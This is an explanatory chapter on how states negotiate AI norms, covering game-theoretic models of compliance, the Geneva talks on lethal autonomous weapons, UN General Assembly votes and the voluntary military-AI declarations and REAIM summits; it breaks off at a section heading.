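# How the great powers negotiate norms for artificial intelligence

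## What an AI norm between states is and how we know what was agreed

A norm for artificial intelligence (AI) between states is a shared standard for building or using AI that states say they will follow, whether or not it is law. Governments have negotiated over such norms for more than a decade: in Geneva on autonomous weapons, at AI summits, in the UN General Assembly and, since 2024, directly between Washington and Beijing. The great powers are the states whose consent or refusal largely decides whether a rule matters. On AI, these are mainly the United States and China, where companies build most of the frontier models, meaning the most capable AI models at a given time. Russia has comparable influence on weapons, and the European Union, though not a state, has it on trade and regulation.

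### Norms, principles and laws

Political scientists use the word "norm" more strictly than diplomats do. *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms* (Finnemore, 2017) uses the standard academic definition, "a collective expectation for the proper behavior of actors with a given identity". Because the expectation must be collective, a government cannot create a norm by announcing one. Finnemore gives the example of stealing trade secrets by hacking. American condemnation alone produced no norm against it, and one began to form only when China, Britain and other members of the G20 signed on. States may then follow a rule they dislike to keep their standing in the group.

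*What Is . . . and Isn’t . . . a Norm?* (2019), a post on the political-science blog Duck of Minerva, breaks the definition of a norm into three parts: a sense of "ought", a defined actor, and a specific action expected of that actor. A statement without the actor or the action is only a principle. "AI should remain under human control", meaning that a person must make a given decision or be able to stop it, is a principle because nobody in particular has to do anything. "No nuclear-armed state will let a machine order a launch" has an actor and an action, and could become a norm if those states came to expect it of each other. Diplomatic texts define human control differently or leave it undefined. Finnemore explains this kind of vagueness by noting that governments like principles because they allow "some fudging about behavioral obligations", whereas a state that accepts a specific duty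 invites others to hold it to account.

Norms are distinct from law. A state can break a norm and stay within the law, or sign a treaty whose aims it does not share. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021), written by experts from 25 states including the United States, China and Russia, says that voluntary norms for cyberspace set standards for responsible behaviour but do not seek to prohibit anything that international law otherwise permits. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's institute for disarmament research, found that diplomats in the UN's cyber talks still mix voluntary expectations with mandatory rules.

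### Forms of agreement, from the weakest to the strongest

The least binding way to record a norm is a pair of parallel statements. Each government publishes its own account of the meeting, called a readout. Neither signs the other's, so each is responsible only for its own wording. A government that later acts against its readout faces some embarrassment, and it can often avoid even that by saying that its version meant something narrower.

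With a jointly worded statement, neither government can fall back on its own version of what was agreed, because the negotiators have settled on one text and both capitals release it. The US State Department, in *International Documents of a Non-Legally Binding Character*, described such statements as a common way to announce the results of diplomatic exchanges or make political commitments. They bind both governments politically but not legally. If one government breaches the statement, the other can quote the agreed words back at it. Where two governments go on to sign an agreement, State Department procedure has officers on each side check that the two originals match each other and the agreed drafts exactly, a check that parallel statements don't have to pass.

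A political declaration is a text that states endorse publicly without taking on a legal duty. Often a small group drafts it and others join later. It commits only the states that endorse it, and one that ignores it damages its reputation. That risk is serious enough for delegations to argue over verbs. A non-binding instrument may carry "significant moral or political weight", as the State Department's *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents* puts it. When a group of states drafted a declaration on protecting civilians in urban warfare, the U.S. government, in its comments on *Elements of a political declaration*, asked for "strengthen" or "promote" in place of "ensure", which it thought might suggest a legal requirement.

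The UN General Assembly addresses its resolutions to every member state, including those that voted against them, but on a subject such as AI it can only recommend. A state that defies a resolution loses some standing in the organisation with the widest membership. How much that matters depends on the state. Finnemore observed that many governments, especially Western ones, feel more pull from UN cyber norms than from those of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, because they identify with the UN. The Assembly can adopt a resolution by majority, but some other bodies require consensus, so any participating state can block a decision and a text emerges only if every great power taking part accepts it.

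Confidence-building measures are practical steps, such as a hotline or advance notice of a test, that lower the risk of misreading the other side. Governments can write them into any kind of text, binding or not. They rank above a resolution because the governments that run them commit to doing something the other side can observe. For a contact network, the UN cyber experts suggested naming people at the policy, diplomatic and technical levels, setting procedures for reaching them in a crisis, and preparing templates for the information a caller should supply. A government that leaves a call unanswered breaches the commitment, which immediately harms both sides because they can't communicate when they most need to.

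A treaty is a written agreement that binds its parties under international law. Under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), parties must perform a treaty in good faith and may not use their domestic law to justify failing to do so. A treaty creates no obligations for other states without their consent. The convention provides no fine for a breach, but it can release the other parties from their own obligations. If one party to a two-state treaty commits a material breach, meaning that it repudiates the treaty or violates a provision essential to its purpose, the other may suspend or end the treaty. If the treaty has more than two parties, the others can do the same by unanimous agreement, and a single party can suspend its own performance if the breach radically changes every party's position. Breaching a cap on AI development would probably meet that condition,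 since one state's cheating would change the situation of all the others.

Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. Adding it to a treaty leaves the parties and the rule unchanged, but obliges each party to let the others check its compliance. The legal consequences of a breach also stay the same, but the other parties are more likely to detect cheating, and to detect it early enough to react.

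*Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (Fife, 2026) sets out provisional conclusions from the International Law Commission, the UN body that studies and codifies international law. Under these conclusions, whether a text is a treaty or a political text depends on whether the participants intended to bind themselves legally, which lawyers have to assess case by case. A label such as "memorandum of understanding" does not settle the question, and even a clause disclaiming legal force is only "normally sufficient", since other provisions may contradict it. In *Information Provided by the United States of America on its Practice*, the U.S. government told the Commission that it reserves "shall" and "agree" for binding texts. It also asked the Commission to stop calling non-binding texts "agreements", but the Commission's drafters kept the word. The U.S. paper also notes that one attraction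 of non-binding texts is that a president can conclude them without the approval of Congress.

### Why rivals might agree at all

Two governments that distrust each other can still want the same thing. A participant in an unofficial US-China dialogue on AI and national security, interviewed for Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), described its setting as one "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". Whether mutual interest is enough to keep them both to a rule depends on what each would gain by breaking it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices, gives a compact way to show this.

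Suppose that the United States and China consider a channel for reporting AI incidents. Tsinghua CISS, a security-studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has published a warning that either side could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation. A working channel reduces that danger for both. A state that staffs its end and gets no answer has wasted its effort and perhaps given away something about its own weaknesses. In invented numbers, with the American payoff first and higher figures better:

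| | China uses the channel | China ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| **United States uses the channel** | 3, 3 | 0, 1 |
| **United States ignores it** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Washington gets a payoff of 1 if it ignores the channel, whatever Beijing does. If it uses the channel, it gets 3 when Beijing does too and 0 when Beijing doesn't. In this situation, which game theorists call an assurance game, neither government gains by cheating on a partner that complies, so the only obstacle is doubt about what the other will do. With these figures, a state does better to use the channel if it thinks the chance of the other doing so is above one in three. A public promise can raise that estimate, and once both sides use the channel, neither has a reason to stop.

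Now suppose the two governments consider a cap on compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI model, measured in operations. Both would be safer under the cap than in a race, but each would be better off still if it secretly kept training larger models while the other complied.

| | China keeps the cap | China cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **United States keeps the cap** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
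| **United States cheats** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here each government does better by cheating, whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other keeps the cap, and 1 instead of 0 if the other cheats. So both cheat and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by keeping the cap. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a promise alone doesn't change it, because each side would like the other to trust its promise while it cheats.

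Repeated play can change this outcome. If the two sides play the game every year, and each answers a breach by abandoning the cap for good, a cheat gains 2 once and then loses 2 in every later year. Keeping the cap is then the better choice if the chance of the arrangement lasting another year is above one half. But this works only if each side can see what the other did, so agreements of this type need verification. Linkage, which makes progress on one issue depend on concessions in another, can also help. A government might ease its export controls (limits on selling goods abroad, here mainly advanced AI chips and the machines that make them) and threaten to restore them after a breach. In the compute table, a penalty worth more than 2 would remove the temptation if it were certain to follow a breach. The less often breaches are detected, the larger the penalty has to be.

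Incident channels, advance notice of risky tests and shared definitions mostly resemble the assurance game. So do some measures to keep dangerous biological knowledge away from small groups, whose success would harm both countries. Caps on training, bans on weapons that would win battles and restraint in cyber operations look more like the prisoner's dilemma. This sorting is debatable because the payoffs depend on what governments believe. A leadership convinced that a model trained above the cap would escape its maker's control would score secret cheating lower than 5. If both leaderships scored it below 3, the cap would become an assurance problem and a credible promise might hold. A leadership that expected the first country past the cap to gain a lasting military lead would score cheating far above 5. Much of the disagreement over whether AI treaties are feasible is about this one payoff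 in the table. A state will also value a hotline much less if it suspects its rival of using the line to gather intelligence or to stall during an attack.

### Who does the talking

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are official talks between governments. Only they can commit a state, so participants keep to their instructions and are slow to try out ideas their governments have not approved. Track 2 talks bring together private experts, often former officials. These talks commit nobody, so the experts can compare definitions, work through a hypothetical crisis or draft language that no government would yet endorse. Track 1.5 talks include both experts and serving officials, with the officials usually attending in a personal capacity, so that ideas reach governments without becoming formal proposals.

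By July 2026, the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, had run an unofficial dialogue with Tsinghua University for seven years. A participant interviewed for *The Beijing Brief* named the state of political relations, which is separate from the academic exchange itself, as one of its main obstacles. Unofficial talks can prepare a norm and keep people in touch when governments are not speaking. But a paper that experts from both countries endorse becomes a norm between states only when the states themselves adopt it.

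### How to weigh the public evidence

Negotiators meet in private, so outsiders have to rely on what the parties release. The best evidence is a text that both governments have published. American law makes publication more likely. A 2022 amendment requires the Secretary of State to send Congress significant non-binding instruments as well as international agreements, and requires the State Department to publish much of this material, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments*. Published texts can still be disputed. *Twilight Existence of Nonbinding International Agreements* recounts how lawyers drew conflicting conclusions about what the Allies had intended at Cairo, Yalta and Potsdam during the Second World War. Some of the ambiguity was probably deliberate.

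One government's readout ranks next. It is good evidence of what that government wants the public to think it promised or obtained, but much weaker evidence about the other side, since one delegation may report a deal when the other heard a proposal. An interview with a named official ranks lower because the official speaks without an agreed text, often to a home audience, and colleagues can disown the remark the next day.

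Press reports that quote anonymous officials are weak evidence of a commitment, because readers cannot tell what the sources saw or why they talked, and the sources do not put their reputations at risk. In July 2026 the Washington Examiner, in *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, relayed a Reuters account in which four unnamed sources expected Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to lead the American side. The White House and the Treasury did not answer the Examiner's request for comment. Such reports can be right about dates and names weeks before any announcement, and they are stronger when several independent sources agree. Participants' later accounts are often the best guide to why a government wanted something, but they are the weakest evidence of what it promised, because memories fade and participants have reputations to protect.

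The working test of agreement is whether both sides published the same commitment, meaning the same actor undertaking the same action, even if the wording differs. In September 2026, the White House and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), both announced a channel for AI incidents, so that commitment passes. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also announced an agreement to call AI "super intelligence", but this fails because it is missing from the Chinese list. The test does not show whether anyone keeps the commitment, and it will miss secret understandings. Those may restrain two governments for a time, but no third state can rely on them or complain when they lapse.

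## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

States have negotiated over military AI for longer in Geneva than anywhere else. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike soldiers and civilians alike. Most of its rules are in five protocols on particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Since 2014 its members have discussed whether to add rules on lethal autonomous weapons systems, meaning weapons that identify, select and engage a target without a human operator stepping in. The convention has 128 member states, among them the United States, China and Russia, and they decide by consensus. In November 2026 they gave themselves two more years to draft an "instrument" and put off deciding whether it would be legally binding.

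### From informal meetings to a draft

At first the members of the convention agreed only to exchange views. They held informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and set up a Group of Governmental Experts at their Fifth Review Conference in 2016. Any member can take part in the group, and diplomats do most of the talking.

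In 2019 the members endorsed 11 guiding principles drawn up by the group. Under these principles, international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies fully to autonomous weapons, and humans stay responsible for decisions to use them because accountability cannot pass to a machine. Few of the 11 require a particular state to take a specific action, so most are not yet norms. Two years later Switzerland (2021), speaking for a group of states that included Norway, South Africa and Sweden, counted the principles as progress but told the Sixth Review Conference that the experts' latest session had "disappointed us deeply".

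Sessions tended to end late at night with a much shorter document than they began with. Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures* describes one that ran until 3 a.m. and produced a minimal text after Russia and the United States objected to references to human control. Acheson's *Road to nowhere* (2022) similarly reports that the first draft at the 2022 session had many elements of a legal response and the final one had no meaningful commitments. Both accounts come from the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, which campaigns for a ban.

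In 2023 the members gave the group a three-year mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, called this "a carefully crafted formula" in the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. States that wanted a treaty could treat the elements as its first draft, while those that did not could point out that an "instrument" might be a political declaration and that "elements" of one are not a complete text.

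The chair worked with a "rolling text", a draft he revised after each round of comments. At the September 2025 session, Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was already a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, more than 70 states took that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

### What the draft would ban and what it would regulate

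Most proposals in Geneva follow a two-tier approach. They would ban autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully and set conditions on the use of all others. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text*, as it stood on 18 December 2025, includes both tiers.

The draft's first tier prohibits the use of autonomous weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are "inherently indiscriminate" or otherwise cannot comply with IHL. It also prohibits using a system whose effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL". States would have to refrain from making, buying, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply, apart from small quantities for training and for developing countermeasures. Little of this is new law, since inherently indiscriminate weapons, for example, are already unlawful whether or not they are autonomous.

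The second tier would change more. Its central sentence begins "Context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed". The stated purpose is to keep the use and effects of the weapons within international law. Five measures follow. A human in a responsible chain of command assesses the legal obligations. Commanders limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. Without human intervention, the system cannot significantly change its own mission parameters, including by learning during the mission. People can deactivate it in time, or it destroys or disables itself. It operates only within a defined perimeter and against military objects.

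Suppose an army sends a drone to hunt enemy artillery. Under these measures, its operators might limit it to one strike on an artillery piece, within an area ten kilometres wide, and set it to self-destruct after forty minutes. No one would have to approve the strike itself. The draft requires people to control the limits within which the weapon acts, but many members of the public who hear "human control" probably imagine a person triggering each strike.

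The key phrase is a compromise. The Pentagon's directive calls for "appropriate" levels of human judgement over the use of force, while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, asks for "meaningful human control". The draft combines parts of both, and "context-appropriate" lets each state decide how much control a given context needs. The tiers also use different verbs. The bans begin "It is prohibited", but the five measures follow "States should ensure", and a government lawyer would read "should" as advice.

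In a working paper for the group's last session, the ICRC (2026) asked for two additions. One was a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. The other would have limited the weapons' targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and not a bridge or a house that an army is using.

### What the great powers and the treaty states want

The United States prefers voluntary norms, such as the political declaration on military AI that it launched in 2023. It has a practical reason to resist binding language, because its own rules are changing. In June 2026, President Trump ordered an update of the Pentagon's 2023 directive, and the new version had not appeared by late September. The American military also relies on AI to help choose targets. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that the military used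 a chatbot made by Anthropic to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran.

Russia maintains that existing international humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons. In a working paper that it cited again at the 2026 conference, it argued that the experts must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests by consensus. Its position overlaps with the American one. The main difference is that Russia has been more willing to hold up a whole meeting over procedure to defend its position.

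The states that want a treaty reply that the drafters of the laws of war did not have automated targeting decisions in mind. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push in November 2026. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. That count is generous, because a state that is open to talks may not want a ban. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported in September that Lex International, a Geneva group that funds work on the issue, had named India and Israel alongside the United States and Russia as the key opponents of negotiations.

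Unlike those opponents, China has endorsed a legally binding instrument since at least 2018, and its *Working paper* (2025) praises the convention's "irreplaceable role" in dealing with indiscriminate weapons. How much China would give up under such an instrument depends on the definition of autonomous weapons.

### China's five criteria, tested on a drone

*China's position on autonomous weapons* lists the five features by which China defined a lethal autonomous weapon in 2018: lethality, autonomy, impossibility of termination, indiscriminate effects and evolution. In a 2022 paper collected in UNIDIR's *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023), China classed weapons as "unacceptable" only if they have all these features. It classed the others as "acceptable", meaning that armies could use them if they stay manageable and comply with international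 humanitarian law.

*An AI drone chose its target as chip controls fail* (Linford, 2026) summarises a New York Times report about a Russian strike drone that killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. The drone made the final choice of target without human involvement, and it ran on a resold Nvidia chip.

Lethality requires an explosive charge big enough to kill, and the drone plainly had one.

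It is less clear whether the drone meets the autonomy criterion. China's definition requires that humans neither intervene nor exercise control during "the entire process of executing a task", but it leaves open when a task begins. People launched this drone and presumably decided where to send it. The drone fails the criterion if the task includes those steps, but meets it if the task begins with the final approach.

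Impossibility of termination means that nobody can stop the weapon once it is active. A drone that has lost its radio link fits that description for the rest of its flight. But if its operators could have called it back during the first ten minutes, or if it carried a self-destruct timer, there was a way to stop it, so it does not meet the definition.

A weapon has indiscriminate effects only if it kills "regardless of conditions, scenarios, or targets". Software that uses a camera image to choose one target over another does discriminate, even if it does so badly or its designers gave it an unlawful category of target. The drone therefore does not meet this criterion, even though its victims were civilians.

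Evolution means that the weapon learns on its own from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected. Small drone computers normally run a model that engineers finished training beforehand, and nothing in the reported facts suggests that this drone's model learned anything in flight, so the drone does not meet this criterion either.

The drone certainly has one of the five features, may have two more and lacks the other two, so China's ban would not cover it. But it would count as an autonomous weapon under the December 2025 draft, which includes any system that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator, even if the target parameters are set in advance. The second-tier conditions would then apply.

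It is hard to think of a weapon in service that has all five features, or of an army that would want one, since its commanders could neither stop it nor know whom it would kill. A sceptic will conclude that China has found a way to support a treaty without restricting its own programmes. A more charitable reading is that China fears uncontrollable machines most and expects separate rules for the "acceptable" class, though the treaty's usefulness would still depend on how strict those rules were.

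### The 2026 outcome

The experts held their last session under the three-year mandate from 31 August to 4 September 2026 and adopted a report by consensus. It characterises a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together", capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target with lethal results and without intervention by a human operator. Earlier drafts had required the components to be "functionally integrated". *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by Aurel Sari in EJIL: Talk!, argues that the change matters more than the chair acknowledged. The old wording excluded, for example, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery able to fire without it. The new wording might cover any networked sensor capable of feeding a targeting decision, and perhaps oblige states to review it as a weapon. Delegations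 may later interpret the agreed wording differently.

The report lost several safeguards on the last day. American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising it behind closed doors, the Washington Post reported, citing three people familiar with the talks and documents it had reviewed. According to IANS's account of the story, the two delegations removed a requirement that the weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner, a provision on ethical considerations, and a requirement that humans review targets identified by AI before an attack. Human Rights Watch added that the report had also lost its references to design and development, to explainability, and to traceability, which would help investigators work out how a system reached a decision. The report kept its statement that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement.

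Only anonymous sources say who demanded what. Some of the deletions are easier to confirm, because the December 2025 draft called for "due regard for ethical considerations" and applied its rules to the "design, development, and use" of the weapons. The words "predictable" and "reliable" do not appear in that draft, so a later version must have added them before the two delegations struck them out.

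The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do with the report. Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday. Over the following days a majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted it within a year. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the operative sentence from draft to draft:

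| Time | Wording on the table |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" in square brackets, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
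| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" in place of "negotiate", with no mention of prohibitions and restrictions |

Lex International publishes Løvold's newsletter, so the account comes from a supporter of a treaty, and it relies partly on hallway talk among delegates. According to one rumor, the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept "negotiations" of any kind. This may have been true, or it may have been a tactic, since a negotiator without the authority to concede is hard to pressure.

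The expert group will meet in 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Switzerland is partly right, because the group may now write an instrument rather than only elements of one. But the decision restricts no weapon and requires only that states keep meeting.

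### How the consensus rule produced this result

When decisions require consensus, the states that care least about reaching an agreement have the most influence over its wording. Suppose the treaty states most want a treaty mandate but prefer a vague mandate to a collapse of the talks, while Russia would accept a collapse but not a treaty mandate. Russia can then keep refusing, and each time the others will weaken the text rather than get nothing. The treaty states made their largest concessions in the last twelve hours, when the talks were closest to collapse.

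This also explains why 98 sympathetic states could not get the word "negotiate" into the document. The United States did not need to block the mandate alone, because it could let Russia take most of the blame for an outcome that suited both countries.

One argument for the consensus rule is that no military power taking part can later dismiss a text from Geneva as a rule that others wrote. The statement that human control and judgement are necessary for compliance with the law is weak, but neither the United States nor Russia blocked it. Switzerland (2024), a submission to the UN, argues more broadly that "no other multilateral forum seems to be better placed" to develop humanitarian rules on these weapons.

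The majority would have a stronger bargaining position if it had an alternative to the Geneva talks. The two possibilities are the UN General Assembly and a treaty among willing states.

### The votes in the General Assembly

Resolutions on autonomous weapons go first to the General Assembly's First Committee, where all members debate disarmament, and then to the full Assembly. The first resolution, in 2023, asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views. The second, in 2024, arranged talks in New York that included all states for the first time, as Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* explains. The third called on the Geneva group to finish its elements with a view to future negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

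| Year | First Committee (for–against–abstaining) | Votes for in the full Assembly | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152 | For | Against |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166 | For | Against |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164 | Against | Against |

*166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* gives the number of yes votes in the full Assembly for the first two years and shows why the committee and Assembly totals differ. In 2024, five states, including Botswana and Grenada, voted yes in the Assembly after not doing so in the committee. The UN General Assembly adopted the third resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions.

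Russia has opposed all three resolutions. The United States switched from supporting to opposing them in 2025, after the Trump administration took office. It made the same switch on a separate resolution about military AI, and told the committee that the text risked starting down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. China abstained in 2023, according to the UN's summary of the committee vote. It appears to have voted for the resolution in 2024 and abstained again in 2025. The EU has no vote of its own. Its members have mostly voted yes, though several of those closest to Russia abstained in 2024.

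The total barely changed when the United States switched its vote, which is some evidence that support for rules does not depend on Washington. But a yes vote commits a government to little, and some governments that support the resolutions would hesitate over a treaty.

### A treaty without the great powers

Supporters of a separate treaty note that states have twice moved negotiations outside the same convention for this reason. In 1996 its members tightened their protocol on landmines but would not ban antipersonnel mines, so Canada invited willing states to negotiate elsewhere, and they concluded the Mine Ban Treaty in 1997. In 2006 the members failed to agree to negotiate on cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area. Norway then started talks that produced the Convention on Cluster Munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty.

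Both treaties still affected states outside them. Most countries that had produced antipersonnel mines stopped, and open trade in them almost disappeared. The United States went decades without using them on a large scale. The last American manufacturer of cluster bombs ended production in 2016, when orders were falling and the weapon had become a political liability. The cluster munitions treaty also changed the bargaining in Geneva. In 2011 the United States, Russia and China all supported a weaker protocol on cluster munitions under the CCW, but around 50 states refused to accept it. Many of them were parties to the stronger convention, which would remain in force even if the talks failed.

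The objection to such a treaty is that it would leave out the states that build and use autonomous weapons, and the record of earlier treaties since 2022 has strengthened that objection. Russia has used mines and cluster munitions heavily in Ukraine, and the United States has supplied Ukraine with both. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave the Mine Ban Treaty, and Lithuania also left the cluster munitions convention, because of the threat from Russia, which had given up neither weapon. In March 2026 ThePrint described these withdrawals as part of the difficult setting for the autonomous weapons talks.

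A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably be harder to maintain than the one on mines. By the 1990s many officers thought antipersonnel mines were of limited use, whereas armies now expect autonomy to matter more each year, especially where jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot. Autonomy is also harder to inspect, because mines in a depot can be counted, but a drone may look the same whether or not its software can choose a target.

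Bode et al. (2023) describe how this problem arose with the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone often credited with the first battlefield use of an autonomous weapon. Its manufacturer insists that it cannot attack "unless an operator pushes the button", and outsiders have struggled to verify which mode it was in during the strikes. If only willing states joined a treaty, they would still face that uncertainty about one another's weapons.

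A separate treaty could still be useful. Many countries buy drones rather than build them, and if enough buyers refused models that lack the controls in the December draft, manufacturers in Turkey, Israel and elsewhere would have a commercial reason to add those controls. US allies that joined would have to settle what they may do in joint operations. The treaty would do much less for people in Zaporizhzhia, because Russia would not join and Ukraine probably would not either.

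The General Assembly could open negotiations by majority vote, as it did in 2016 for the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. Governments that want the great powers to join a treaty have a reason to wait for the Geneva group to finish in 2028, though either the United States or Russia can still block a binding protocol then.

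## The voluntary declarations on military AI

The Geneva talks cover only weapons that choose targets without an operator, but armies also use AI to sort intelligence, plan supplies and suggest targets for an officer to approve. During American and Israeli airstrikes on Iran between February and April 2026, US forces used a system called Maven to help identify targets, as Klare reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026). Since 2023, governments have made two attempts to set norms for all such uses without a treaty. The United States drafted a declaration and collected endorsements, and the Netherlands and South Korea started the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits.

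### The American declaration

The U.S. State Department published its *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* on 16 February 2023, during the first REAIM summit in The Hague. It listed 12 practices. After months of consultation with other governments, the department issued a revised text with 10 measures in November, the version other states have endorsed.

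Under the final *Political Declaration*, an army that buys software to rank possible artillery targets from drone video should take steps, such as a legal review, to ensure that it uses the software lawfully. If mistakes could have grave consequences, senior officials should oversee the project. The developers should define what the software is for, and testers should check that it works for that purpose throughout its life, including after updates. The officers who use it should learn its limits and the danger of automation bias, the tendency to trust an answer because a machine gave it. The army should also have safeguards against failure, such as a way to switch the software off if it behaves unexpectedly.

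All ten measures use the verb "should". Several are also weaker than their February versions:

| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal review | "Effective steps" to ensure that forces use AI only lawfully | "Appropriate steps" |
| Human judgement | Personnel exercise care, "including appropriate levels of human judgment" | Personnel exercise "appropriate care" |
| Principles for military AI | Adopt, publish and implement them | Adopt and implement them |
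| Methods and data | Auditable | Auditable by the state's own defence personnel |
| Switching off | Engineers build the ability into the system | One example of a suitable safeguard |
| Nuclear weapons | Humans keep control of decisions on their use | No clause |

The phrase about human judgement was the Pentagon's, so the pressure to remove it probably came from other governments, many of which prefer "human control". The February preamble required the use of AI in armed conflict to comply with international humanitarian law, while the November one requires all military use of AI to comply with international law. The November version also adds a warning about automation bias and a request that states consider how AI could help protect civilians.

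Vice President Kamala Harris announced 32 endorsements of the declaration on 1 November 2023, according to the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy. Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries* put the number at 47 later that month. By the end of 2024 it was close to 60. Neither China nor Russia endorsed the declaration.

### Three summits, three texts

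The REAIM texts became more specific over time. The "Call to Action" from The Hague mainly invited states to draw up national strategies and principles. In Seoul in 2024, the "Blueprint for Action" added that people should remain involved in the development and use of military AI, including through human judgement and control over the use of force. The third text, "Pathways to Action" (REAIM, 2026), came from A Coruña in Spain. Its first paragraph begins with the benefits of military AI, such as keeping soldiers out of danger, and then turns to the risks.

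The Spanish text has 20 principles. Waldersee's Reuters report on the summit, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), lists the main ones in the version published by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. States affirm that humans are responsible for AI-powered weapons, and they encourage clear chains of command, risk assessments, robust testing, and training for operators. They also agree to share information about how they oversee military AI, but only "where consistent with national security", which each government judges for itself.

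| Text | Governments attending | Endorsements | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Not tied to a summit | 47 by late November 2023 | Drafted it | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| REAIM, The Hague, 2023 | About 80 | More than 50 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Not invited |
| REAIM, Seoul, 2024 | More than 90 | More than 60 | Endorsed | Attended, did not endorse | Not invited |
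| REAIM, A Coruña, 2026 | 85 | 35 on the day, later 45 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, pointed out that the A Coruña summit produced the first REAIM text that neither the United States nor China supported. RSIS was unsure whether there would be a fourth summit (RSIS 2026).

The great powers have only partly explained their positions. In The Hague, China's representative urged countries to work through the United Nations and oppose the pursuit of "absolute military advantage" through AI, but China still endorsed the text. After the Seoul summit, its foreign ministry described China's general approach to AI without naming an objection to the blueprint. Some observers inferred that a passage on nuclear weapons may have been the obstacle.

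Observers also had to infer why support fell in A Coruña. Several attendees and delegates told Waldersee that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. That may explain some of the European absences, but not China's. The closest thing to an official American reason is the US delegation's warning against global governance at the UN. That warning, which the Arms Control Association reported three months earlier, concerned a different text.

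The list of 45 endorsers in the *A Coruña Declaration* (Spanish Foreign Ministry, 2026) allows a rough check on the story about transatlantic tension. Five EU members are missing from the list: Poland, Slovakia and the three Baltic states. All five depend heavily on American protection against Russia, so they had a reason to avoid annoying Washington. But they had all co-sponsored the 2025 General Assembly resolution on military AI, which the United States opposed. Perhaps they were more cautious in A Coruña because the resolution mostly arranged a meeting, whereas the declaration set out how their own armies should behave.

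### The General Assembly resolutions

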